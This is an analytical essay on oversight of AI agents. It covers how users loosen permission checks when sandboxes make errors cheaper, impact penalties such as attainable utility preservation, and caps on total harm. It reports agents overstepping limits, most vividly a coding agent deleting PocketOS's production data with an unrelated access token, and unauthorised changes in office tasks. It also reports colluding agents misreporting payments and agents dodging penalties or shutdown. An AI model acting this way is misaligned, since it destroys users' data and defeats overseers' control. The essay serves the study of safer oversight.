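| Left the sandbox after a second AI agent approved them | 713 |
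| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Without the second agent, the user would have had to answer 720 requests. With it, the user answered 3.

A sandbox lowers the harm per error, so we can use it to test whether people respond by loosening control. The second agent, an automatic reviewer, replaces a human check with an automatic one, which affects the number of errors. In this example, the sandbox accounts for about 93% of the actions that ran without anyone's approval.

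But fewer permission requests don't necessarily mean more errors. If the user would have approved every request anyway, the sandbox only saved them some clicking.

### What the approvals were worth

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests were probably for harmless commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve.

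A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

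The testers weren't working on their own code, so a mistake would have done them little harm. Developers whose own projects are at risk may be more careful. If so, part of the poor result is an example of people accepting weaker grounds when errors do them little harm.

If the 13.6% is about right, removing human approval adds few errors. Of 100 dangerous commands an agent proposes, about 86 would run if a human had to approve each one, and all 100 would run otherwise, an increase of 16%. By the break-even rule, a sandbox that replaces human approval lowers total harm if it cuts the harm per error by more than about 14%, provided that the agent proposes no more dangerous commands than before. A sandbox with no network access should easily achieve that for data leaks, but it does less to limit damage to files inside the workspace.

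Users also loosen control when no safety measure justifies it. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a permission request, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this unsafe in most situations, and the setting's name includes the word "dangerously". Trębacz and colleagues saw similar behaviour among Codex users, who switched to full access because constant requests frustrated them.

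As with the Taser, the effect of a sandbox depends on what it replaces. If it replaces careful approval, people have given up a check on the agent in exchange for a limit on the damage. Total harm almost certainly falls if the agent previously had full access, even though the user answers no more approval requests than before.

Experience also seems to affect how much freedom people give AI. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. This increase more likely reflects growing trust in the agent, or people discovering the setting, than a halving of the harm from each error. Experienced users still supervised the agent, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users.

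Among customers in the same study who had built their own agents on Claude, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of actions on the most complex ones, such as searching for unknown security flaws. The simple edits were surely less risky on the whole, so this difference counts against the idea that people relax mainly when errors do little harm. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. People may therefore loosen control more for convenience than because the stakes are low.

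### Irreversible actions and measured harm

Agents mostly do things that people can undo. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. If errors were equally common in both kinds of action, irreversible errors would cause half of the total harm once each did 124 times as much damage as a reversible one. Losing a customer database could easily do more than 124 times as much damage as a bad file edit.

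Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and most of that work consists of reading and changing files. This explains the low share more simply than the idea that people reserve irreversible actions for themselves, though the share fits both. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, before automatic approval became the default, and they can't show what customers' own software did with an action afterwards.

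None of this measures harm. The closest figures come from sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review in May and June 2026, among users who had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where the classifier decides instead of the user.

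Harm that nobody asked for resembles harm from errors more closely than anything in the police records does. But 6.3% and 2.4% are shares of flagged sessions, not totals. Total harm of this kind would still rise if auto mode led to more than 2.6 times as many flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions.

Company customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. If flagged sessions also grew by 25%, serious unrequested harm would fall by about half. But the number of sessions may have grown much more. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes usually opening three or four sessions in parallel and checking on them when necessary. If Kai previously ran one at a time, and all sessions are equally likely to be flagged, three sessions at the lower rate of harm would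 cause more harm in total than one at the higher rate.

Kai goes back to approving each step when the work affects other teams. On the third view, someone who ignores harm to others would do the opposite. But Kai has to face these colleagues afterwards, so he has a reason to be careful that he might not have with strangers.

Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and Anthropic sells the product that came out better. The comparison doesn't test the effect of making errors less harmful, because auto mode is designed to prevent harmful actions, not to make them easier to undo. It doesn't support the fear that looser human control has raised total harm, but it can't rule it out. Bhatia and Neuman's worry that developers will weaken their checks because rollback is easy remains untested.

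### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Outside software, a pilot programme in Utah ties an AI system's freedom to the risk of what it may do. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering an app there that issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

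The AI can prescribe only topical treatments, which are applied to the skin. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that people with severe or complicated acne see a human doctor instead. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, gave a related reason for starting with acne: topical drugs treat it quite well. The wrong cream can irritate the skin or leave the acne untreated, but it will rarely do worse.

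The state seems to have accepted less supervision partly because errors would do little harm, but it also expects to learn from the early stages how common errors are. If physicians find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, though, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean 600 serious errors among 100,000 patients. Fadul told KSL that the company had also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which helps if those cases resembled the patients who now use the app.

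People don't always loosen their control of an AI quickly when the stakes are low. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions but may not change a treatment or handle addictive drugs. About three months in, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Even so, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the pilot. The department answered the letter in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

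The acne pilot has no results on total harm yet, but it could eventually provide better data than the police records, because Nolla has to send the state monthly reports that include the number of patients and any outcomes it has observed. A subscription costs $4.99 a month, so the app may well attract people who would never have booked a dermatologist's appointment, some of whom will benefit while others get a prescription they didn't need.

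Expanding the programme is probably riskier than prescribing the creams. Fadul hopes it will one day treat patients as young as 13, and sees promise in using it for urinary tract infections and influenza. The company is also exploring birth control. If a good record with creams is used to justify prescribing pills with the same light supervision, each error will do more harm while the threshold stays the same.

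### When an AI system thinks its errors are harmless

An AI system can also act more freely on its own if it treats its errors as harmless. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a company's network and tell it that the network is a simulation, but a setup mistake has connected the model to a real network. The model might find signs that the company is real and still carry on because the testers have told it that its actions can't hurt anyone.

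In the threshold model, this is the actor who badly underestimates the harm per error. Breaking into a company's system in a simulation harms nobody, so almost any action is acceptable. The same threshold is far too high when the company is real. The testers would make a similar mistake if they let the model attack freely because they thought it couldn't affect anything outside the test.

Even if this happened, it wouldn't show that the word "simulation" had made the model reckless. Testers would also have to give the model the same task and tell it that the network is real. It might ignore that too, because of a strong tendency to finish any task it is given.

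### Robodebt

We have to go back to Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme that began full operation in 2016, to find an automated system with known totals. It involved no machine learning. A program compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their yearly income in tax records, and people were asked to explain any difference. If they didn't, the program spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

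This gives wrong results for anyone with uneven earnings. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so the program assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and she seems to have claimed too much.

Officials used to look into such differences themselves, and could ask an employer for records. The new system left that work to the recipients, who had to find payslips from years earlier. A Senate committee that investigated the scheme in 2017 reported that the government went from about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

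The government estimated at the time that about one in five people who got a letter turned out to owe nothing. At 20,000 letters a week, that makes 4,000 wrong letters a week, or 208,000 a year at that pace. Even if every one of the old system's 20,000 yearly cases had been wrong, the number of errors would have grown about tenfold. Total harm would then have risen unless each wrong letter did less than about a tenth as much harm as before, and there is no reason to think it did, since contesting a letter had become harder.

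The Federal Court of Australia, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), put the total at about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them, roughly A$2,000 each, and agreed to repay it. Repayment couldn't undo all the harm. The royal commission that reported on the scheme in 2023 heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

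Robodebt therefore shows how quickly total harm can rise when an organisation removes human checks from an automated process. It is a much weaker example of low-harm errors causing the problem. Automation had made the letters cheap to send without making them less harmful to receive, and the main motive was to save money. The right to contest a debt may have made the errors look easy to correct, but recipients had to do the work of correcting them. People who hold the third view warn about this situation, in which the organisation responsible bears almost none of the harm.

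### Software releases

Software teams that often release changes are a more encouraging case. DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys such teams every year, and its *Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (2024) groups them by performance.

| | Best-performing group | Worst-performing group |
|---|---|---|
| How often they release changes | Several times a day, as needed | Once every one to six months |
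| Share of releases that fail | 5% | 40% |
| Time to recover from a failure | Less than an hour | A week to a month |

DORA estimates that the best group makes 182 times as many software releases as the worst, with a failure rate eight times lower. The best group therefore has about 23 times as many failures a year, but it recovers from them about 2,300 times faster. If the harm from a failure were proportional to the time it lasts, the best group's total harm would be only 1% of the worst group's. Recovery time doesn't capture all the harm, since restoring a service won't bring back leaked data. Still, the best group's total harm would be lower as long as its average failure did less than one twenty-third as much damage as the worst group's.

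We can't conclude that frequent, reversible releases caused the difference. The teams reported their own results, and skilled teams may both release more often and make fewer mistakes. These teams also usually have to repair their own failures, which gives them an incentive to stay careful. A police officer or a welfare department has much less of this incentive.

Teams that use more AI have so far tended to have less reliable releases. In the 2024 report, a 25% increase in a team's AI use was associated with an estimated 7.2% fall in stability, which reflects how often releases fail or need rework. DORA's next report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), covered nearly 5,000 people, about 90% of whom used AI at work. By then, teams that used more AI delivered software faster, but their releases were still less stable.

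This could be because easy rollback makes teams careless, but DORA suggested a different cause in 2024. It said AI makes it easy to write a lot of code, so each release gets larger, and large releases fail more often. Teams would then be failing more because they gave up small changes, not because small changes led them to take more risks. The surveys don't measure whether failures became more or less harmful, so they can't show whether total harm rose or fell.

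### From cheap errors to total harm

It is well established that people loosen their control of coding agents when the agents' errors do less harm. Developers describe this as their policy, and the fall in permission requests after Anthropic introduced its sandbox is too large to be a coincidence. People also loosen control because they get impatient with requests, come to trust the agents more, and give them long tasks.

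The claim that looser control leads to more errors is mostly conjecture. Human approval seems to have stopped few dangerous actions, so most of any increase in errors would have to come from people giving agents more work. The extra pull requests and parallel sessions suggest they are doing so, but nobody has published how many of the added actions were wrong.

Nobody has yet observed a modern AI system in which errors became less harmful, people gave the system more freedom, and total harm rose as a result. In Robodebt, total harm rose but harm per error did not fall, and the DORA surveys suggest that a large enough fall in harm per error can outweigh many more failures. People therefore seem likely to keep giving agents more freedom as errors become easier to contain, but it is quite uncertain whether this will increase total harm.

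## What limits on AI impact restrain, and what they leave free

People give AI agents more freedom when they expect mistakes to do little harm, so it matters how much of the harm their safeguards cover. Researchers first tried to build limits into an AI system's goal, so that it would choose less disruptive ways to do its task. Companies now mostly limit agents from outside, with sandboxes, undo functions and permissions.

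### Penalties for changing the world

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed giving an AI the goal U = u − μR, where R measures how much the AI changes the world. R is hard to define because every action changes something, and tiny changes can grow, as they do in the weather. Among other options, they suggest describing the world with billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates the probability of each combination of values if it is switched on and if it is not, and R is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any combination. Making a few paperclips would hardly change these probabilities, but an AI could not take over the world's factories without disturbing some of the variables.

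Later researchers proposed measures that a program can actually calculate, at least in a small simulated world. The simplest is to penalise an agent if it can no longer get back to an earlier state. But then breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred, because either makes the earlier state unreachable. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, solved this by averaging over all possible states:

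penalty = (1/n) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, b is the baseline state that designers compare it with, and the sum runs over all n possible states x. R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x, from 0 if it can never get there to 1 if it is already there. Because of the "max", states that have become easier to reach add nothing to the sum, so the penalty is the average loss of reachability.

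Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used goals instead of states. Besides its real task, the agent has a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue but has to remain able to pursue. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises any action that changes this ability:

penalty(s, a) = Σ wᵢ × |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

In this formula, s is the current state and a is the action being considered. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, regardless of direction, and the weights wᵢ sum to 1. Turner and colleagues weight all goals equally and divide the result by the average of Qᵢ(s, do nothing) to get a proportion. They then multiply this by λ, which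 has the same role as μ, and subtract it from the task reward.

The auxiliary goals can be random, because many goals depend on the same things. For example, an agent that wrecks a factory's machines makes it harder to produce anything there. In one test game, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

### A box in a corner

Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalty in a game where a box stands between a robot and its destination. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the robot earns 50 points for arriving and loses 1 for each step. It can arrive in 5 steps by pushing the box down into a corner, where the box is stuck for good, or in 7 by pushing it to the right. At the start, the robot could move the box to any of five places, counting its starting place.

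Suppose there are also three auxiliary goals, worth 8, 6 and 6 if the robot does nothing. Pushing the box into the corner changes these values to 0, 6 and 9, because the first goal needs the box in the open and the third rewards having it in the corner. Pushing the box to the right changes them to 7, 6 and 6.

| | Push into the corner | Push to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Points for the task | 45 | 43 |
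| Places the box can still go | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0.8 | 0 |
| Attainable utility penalty | 11/20 = 0.55 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| Points minus attainable utility penalty, with λ = 20 | 34 | 42 |

Without a penalty, the robot puts the box in the corner to save two steps. With attainable utility preservation, it takes the longer route for any penalty weight λ between 4 and 860. Below 4, the penalty is too weak to change the robot's route, and above 860, the robot does better by staying where it is.

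That range is wide, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that in practice it may be very narrow or not exist. Someone who starts with a penalty so strong that the AI does nothing, then weakens it step by step, could jump straight from a useless AI to a dangerous one. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of a chemical plant whose AI is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that emits a little poison over one that emits a lot of harmless oxygen, and changing λ won't fix that.

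### The choice of baseline

A poor baseline can make an agent behave strangely. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' games, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible. A baseline in which the agent never acted avoids this, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But under this baseline, an agent that earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt may then put the vase back, because it would have broken without the agent.

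Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it later. To include delayed effects, it also predicts what will happen over the next few steps. With this baseline, their agent achieved the best outcome in all five test games, one of which required it to leave its own off switch alone. An agent that escapes being switched off becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, so the penalty has to include gains as well as losses to discourage this.

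Doing nothing can be a bad standard for measuring impact, though. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, so a car judged against that outcome gets no penalty for spilling coffee inside it. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that leaves the front door open when it goes shopping, so that the wind may knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and then has no further reason to close the door.

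### From small games to working agents

Most of the early tests used tiny grids like these. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended attainable utility preservation to a larger game with many possible side effects. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Overman and Bayati applied a similar penalty to a language model playing a text adventure. The rate of avoidable ethical violations fell from 21.5% to between 6% and 13%, depending on the target they set. They say their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

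AI agents still often change things they shouldn't. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 simulated office tasks. The models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. A user who checks only whether the task was done would miss the unauthorised changes in those successful runs.

For such agents, developers mostly rely on limits outside the model, such as sandboxes and undo functions. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the state before every destructive action. Reversible-only permissions let an agent act alone only if someone can undo the action. *POLAR* (2026) scores actions by how reversible they are. An action with an exact inverse scores highest, one with only a partial remedy scores lower, and one with no remedy scores zero.

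*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that agents use into five classes. An action counts as exactly reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. By the paper's draft labels, 333 of the tools only read information, and only 31 of the other 203 are exactly reversible. A rule that allowed only exactly reversible changes would therefore block about 85% of those 203 tools unless a person approved each use. This gives owners a strong reason to accept a looser definition of "reversible".

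### A hundred small actions

Suppose each of 100 independent actions leaves open 99% of the options that were open before it. Afterwards, 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original options remain. After 500 such actions, less than 1% remain. These figures depend on the actions being independent. If they all closed off the same 1%, the other 99% would stay open no matter how many actions were taken.

An impact penalty may not prevent small harms from adding up, because the agent still acts whenever the reward exceeds the penalty. Suppose each action earns 1 point and removes 1% of the remaining options. If λ, the penalty's weight, is 50, each action is penalized half a point, so the agent takes all 100 actions and gains 50 points overall. With λ above 100, it would take none. No value of λ makes it stop after ten, because Turner and colleagues' baseline compares each action with doing nothing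 from that point, when the earlier losses have already happened. Comparing with a world where the agent never acted would include those losses, but the hundredth action would add only 0.37 percentage points to the total, so it would add less to the penalty than the first.

Permissions have the same gap. *Revisable by Design* (2026) derives a bound for a task in which a share ρ of an agent's actions leaves nothing costly to undo. In n steps, the expected number of actions with an unavoidable cost is at least (1 − ρ) × n. If ρ is 99%, the expected number is at least 1 in 100 steps and at least 100 in 10,000 steps.

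The problem gets harder with several agents. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), a survey, noted that existing work had studied only one agent at a time. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) covers agents that each know their own task but not the combined effects of their actions. A separate monitor penalises them when side effects occur. This could work inside one company, but agents from different companies usually have no common monitor.

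Armstrong and Levinstein recognised that a series of low-impact AIs might have a large impact together, and they describe a way to use this. Two AIs each calculate one coordinate for a laser that will deflect an asteroid. Each assumes that the other is switched off, in which case the laser will miss and its own answer will change nothing. Both answers therefore count as low-impact, but together they save the Earth. To prevent unwanted combinations, they suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but they call this a patch. It might stop AIs from working together on a harmful plan, but it seems much less useful against thousands of agents that each use up a little of something without any plan.

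### Actions that only look reversible

Suppose the work of undoing a mistake counts as 1 unit of harm, but one mistake in a thousand also causes an irreversible loss of 1,000 units. The rare loss doubles the average harm per mistake to 2 units, so in the threshold model an actor who overlooks this loss accepts too high a chance of being wrong.

| | Counts all the harm | Counts only the cost of undoing |
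|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1/(1 + 2) = 33% | 1/(1 + 1) = 50% |
| Errors per 1,000 cases | 56 | 125 |
| Expected harm | 111 | 250 |

The second actor does more than twice as much harm and may not notice for a long time. With 1,000 cases a month, it makes 125 errors, so a serious loss happens about once every eight months on average. There is a 47% chance that the first six months pass without one. Until one happens, the harm is 125 units a month, as the actor expected. Deaths after Taser use were hard to assess for the same reason.

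A slightly larger mistake about the risk does far more harm. If one error in a hundred causes the large loss, the harm per error is 11, and the actor should accept at most an 8% chance of being wrong. Expected harm would then be 38 units, compared with 1,375 if the actor still counts only the work of undoing errors.

Such misjudgements are easy to make. Tools often come with hints about whether they are destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their own classes, the result differed from their draft label for 118 of 481 tools, and it was less serious for 33 of those. Their own labels are uncertain too. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI and moved 67 to a more serious class.

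They also found that undoing an action can cause damage. Restoring a file from a saved copy erased changes a colleague had made in the meantime. Deleting a database table an agent had created by mistake also deleted a row someone had since added. In both cases everything looked as it had before the agent acted, so a test that checked only for the original state would have counted the undo as a success.

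A data loss on 24 April 2026 shows how much damage a wrong guess can do. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem during a routine job in a test environment. The agent tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the company's live data and its backups, which Railway stored on the same volume.

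When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A language model's later account is weak evidence of why it acted, but if this one is accurate, the agent was like the actor who overlooks the rare large loss.

A person could easily have misjudged this action as reversible too, because that depended on how the volume was deleted. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that users who delete a volume on its website have 48 hours to change their minds. The same deletion through the API, the interface that programs such as agents use, took effect at once. Another customer had lost a database this way on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window in the documentation covered only deletions on the website.

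Railway (2026) has since introduced the same 48-hour delay for deletions through the API, and Tom's Hardware reports that PocketOS got its data back. But PocketOS needed Railway's help to recover the data, and the recovery came too late to prevent much of the harm. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

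### The same limit in different hands

The harm from an error can differ even when the agent's permission and the effort needed to undo the error are the same. Suppose an agent is allowed to change one entry in a record, and anyone can restore the old entry in a minute. On a hobby website, a wrong entry does almost no harm. In a hospital's list of allergies, it could lead a nurse to give a patient the wrong drug before anybody notices.

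Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that safety depends on the whole system of people, organisations and incentives around a technology, not just on the component. For example, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX had already worked well in a military aircraft. The MAX version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and fatal crashes followed. A software company's success in undoing an agent's mistakes is similarly weak evidence that the same limits will be enough in a clinic.

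Who sets the limit also matters. Turner and colleagues say that λ roughly reflects how wrong the designers think the agent's goal might be. But a higher λ also means less work from the agent, so an owner who gets all the benefit and bears a quarter of the harm has a reason to set λ too low.

Even a strong penalty may protect the agent's options rather than other people's. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure what the agent can still do. Suppose an agent moves customers' files to a folder that only it can open, so the customers can't get at them. The agent can move the files back at any time, so it has lost almost no reachable states and incurs almost no relative reachability penalty.

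### What the designers were trying to prevent

The researchers who proposed impact penalties were trying to prevent large or irreversible harm, not to reduce the total harm from everyday mistakes. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a very powerful AI to leave the world mostly as it was, even if someone gave it a careless goal. Naiff and Goel describe the purpose as preventing catastrophe, and Turner and colleagues wanted designers to be able to correct a badly chosen goal before the agent had done irreversible damage. A penalty that let through a thousand wrong file edits but stopped an AI from seizing a power grid would succeed by these standards.

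For repeated actions, the reply works fairly well as long as there is only one AI with one task. Armstrong and Levinstein also cap u, the reward for the task. An AI that earns its full reward for ten paperclips has no reason to make a million, so it can't keep justifying more impact by doing more work. But a company's agent gets a new job every few minutes, each with a new reward. Naiff and Goel add that a penalty on gaining power applies to the agent's own abilities, so the agent may be able to avoid it by creating another agent that has no such penalty.

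The reply is less convincing for actions that only look reversible. These penalties are meant to prevent rare disasters, but they depend on the agent's prediction of its own impact. If it wrongly predicts that a deletion will affect only a test environment, the penalty will be small. A more capable AI should make fewer such mistakes, though each could do more damage. Naiff and Goel also worry that an AI might distort its own model of the world so that its impact seems small.

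Where an AI is deployed and who deploys it matter less for catastrophes. Naiff and Goel suggest that people who disagree about what is good may still agree about what counts as a large change, and the destruction of a city is a large change whoever owns the AI that caused it. Such agreement doesn't help with smaller harms. A wrong entry in an allergy list can kill a patient, yet it is a tiny change to the world by almost any of these measures.

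## Designs that keep total harm from rising

Impact penalties and sandboxes limit what one action can change, but they don't limit the combined harm from thousands of small mistakes. The most direct remedy is to cap total harm.

### A cap on total harm

In the threshold model, an actor who bears all the harm causes 45 units of harm a month when each error causes 9. If a safety measure cuts the harm per error to 4, total harm rises to 80 units a month. A rule that holds the total at 45 would allow the actor 45/4 = 11.25 errors a month, which corresponds to a threshold of 15%.

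| Harm per error | Errors allowed | Threshold | Actions | Net result with the cap | Net result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 10% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 11.25 | 15% | 150 | 93.75 | 100 |
| 1 | 45 | 30% | 300 | 210 | 250 |
| 0.25 | 180 | 60% | 600 | 375 | 400 |

The actor loses fairly little under the cap because it can still do more as errors become less harmful. But this actor already bears the losses from every error, so it needed no outside restraint.

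A cap on total harm helps more when the actor bears only a quarter of the harm. Without a cap, reducing the harm per error from 36 to 16 units raises total harm from 180 to 320 units and worsens the combined result for everyone from −85 to −140. With a cap of 180, the combined result improves to −41.25. Other people suffer 135 units of harm, the same as before the reduction, instead of the 240 they would suffer without a cap. The actor's net gain is 93.75 units instead of 100.

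The combined result is still negative because the starting total of 180 units was too high. At 16 units per error, the best total for everyone would be about 28 units. The old level is a convenient cap because people can measure it, but it may have been far too high.

### Error budgets

Software companies already use something similar. Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, set an "error budget" for each service. Google's chapter *Embracing Risk* describes the method. Product managers choose what share of requests must succeed, and the remaining share is the budget. Monitoring software counts the failures, and developers may release new versions as long as some budget is left.

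*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a game service with a target of 99.9% successful requests. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, its error budget is 1,000 failures. If more requests fail, the team halts all releases except security fixes and urgent repairs until the service is back within its target. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review.

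Developers who want to release new features therefore have a reason to avoid failures. Google reports that they start asking for more testing when the budget is nearly gone, because they don't want to stall their own launch. But a freeze also holds up useful work. Google Cloud (2018) calls it a drastic last resort and suggests milder steps, such as agreeing to spend more of the team's time on reliability.

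An error budget is a share of requests, so unlike a cap on harm, it grows with use. A service allowed to fail on 0.1% of requests could fail 10,000 times in ten million. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) apply this formula to AI agents, multiplying the permitted error rate by the number of decisions. They would give agents more freedom while plenty of budget remains and less as it runs out. A company that used this formula and ran ten times as many agents would get ten times the budget. It could also get more permitted errors by having its agents make thousands of trivial decisions that almost never go wrong.

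One advantage of a budget that counts errors over one that counts harm is that better rollback doesn't make room for more errors, because an error that takes a second to undo uses as much of the budget as one that takes a week. The drawback is that serious errors count no more than trivial ones. As an example, Google compares a contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger.

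The method also depends on who controls the budget. Google says it works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop launches, but it also lets a team loosen its target if the team has trouble releasing new features. Letting teams do this may be sensible when the company loses customers over every outage, but it would be a poor rule for an actor who bears only a quarter of the harm.

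### One budget for many agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, propose capping the harm that nobody can undo. They simulated a company where 50 AI agents buy supplies. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in the period. A price alert prompts all the agents to buy at once.

When only the individual limits applied, every order was within the rules, but losses averaged 2.4 times what the company could tolerate. Those limits were enough for ten agents, but with a thousand, losses reached 48 times the tolerable level.

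In the alternative design, software outside the agents keeps one running account for the whole company. Before each order, it charges the account 52% of the price, because only about one order in twenty would lose more than that. It refuses any order that would take the account over the limit. Losses stayed within the limit in all 300 runs and averaged about half of it.

Checking before the action matters because a later check can come too late. A system that stopped all the agents when it detected that losses had reached the limit did well if it detected this immediately, but losses reached 2.2 times the limit if the delay was as long as the buying spree.

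This cap covers losses from good and bad orders alike because the software can't identify which orders are errors, so it blocks some useful work. It let through only 14% of the orders in the spree, and once the budget was gone, ordinary purchases had to wait for the next period. Letting a person approve a limited number of extra orders restored most of the ordinary purchases but added $75,000 in losses that someone had knowingly accepted.

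The period a cap covers also matters. When the budget was reset three times during a slow series of purchases, 72% of them got through. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) proposes a separate budget for each workflow, meaning one task with many steps. If a step would exceed what is left, the software refuses it, returns to the earlier state and tries another action. This could prevent one task from going badly wrong, but the total harm allowed still rises with the number of tasks an owner runs, because each task gets its own budget.

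### When the count misses some of the harm

A cap on total harm depends on an accurate estimate of the harm each error does. Suppose an owner caps harm at 45 units and thinks each error does 1 unit when it really does 4. The cap then allows 45 errors, which do 180 units of harm, while the owner records only 45 units and appears to have stayed within the limit.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found the same problem in their simulation. Losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs when the software charged half the correct amount for each order, and in 77% when colluding agents passed off final payments as refundable. Charging four times the correct amount blocked 95% of the value the agents wanted to spend. That mistake is much easier to notice, because people complain when their work stops. It therefore seems wise to charge too much at first and reduce the charge as evidence comes in.

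Counting minor harms as zero is especially risky. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes a way for agents to choose tools, with a penalty of 0 for low-risk tools, 1 for medium-risk ones and 4 for high-risk ones. This scale is reasonable for finding the safest way to do one task, but if a cap on total harm used it, even a million low-risk errors would not count toward the cap.

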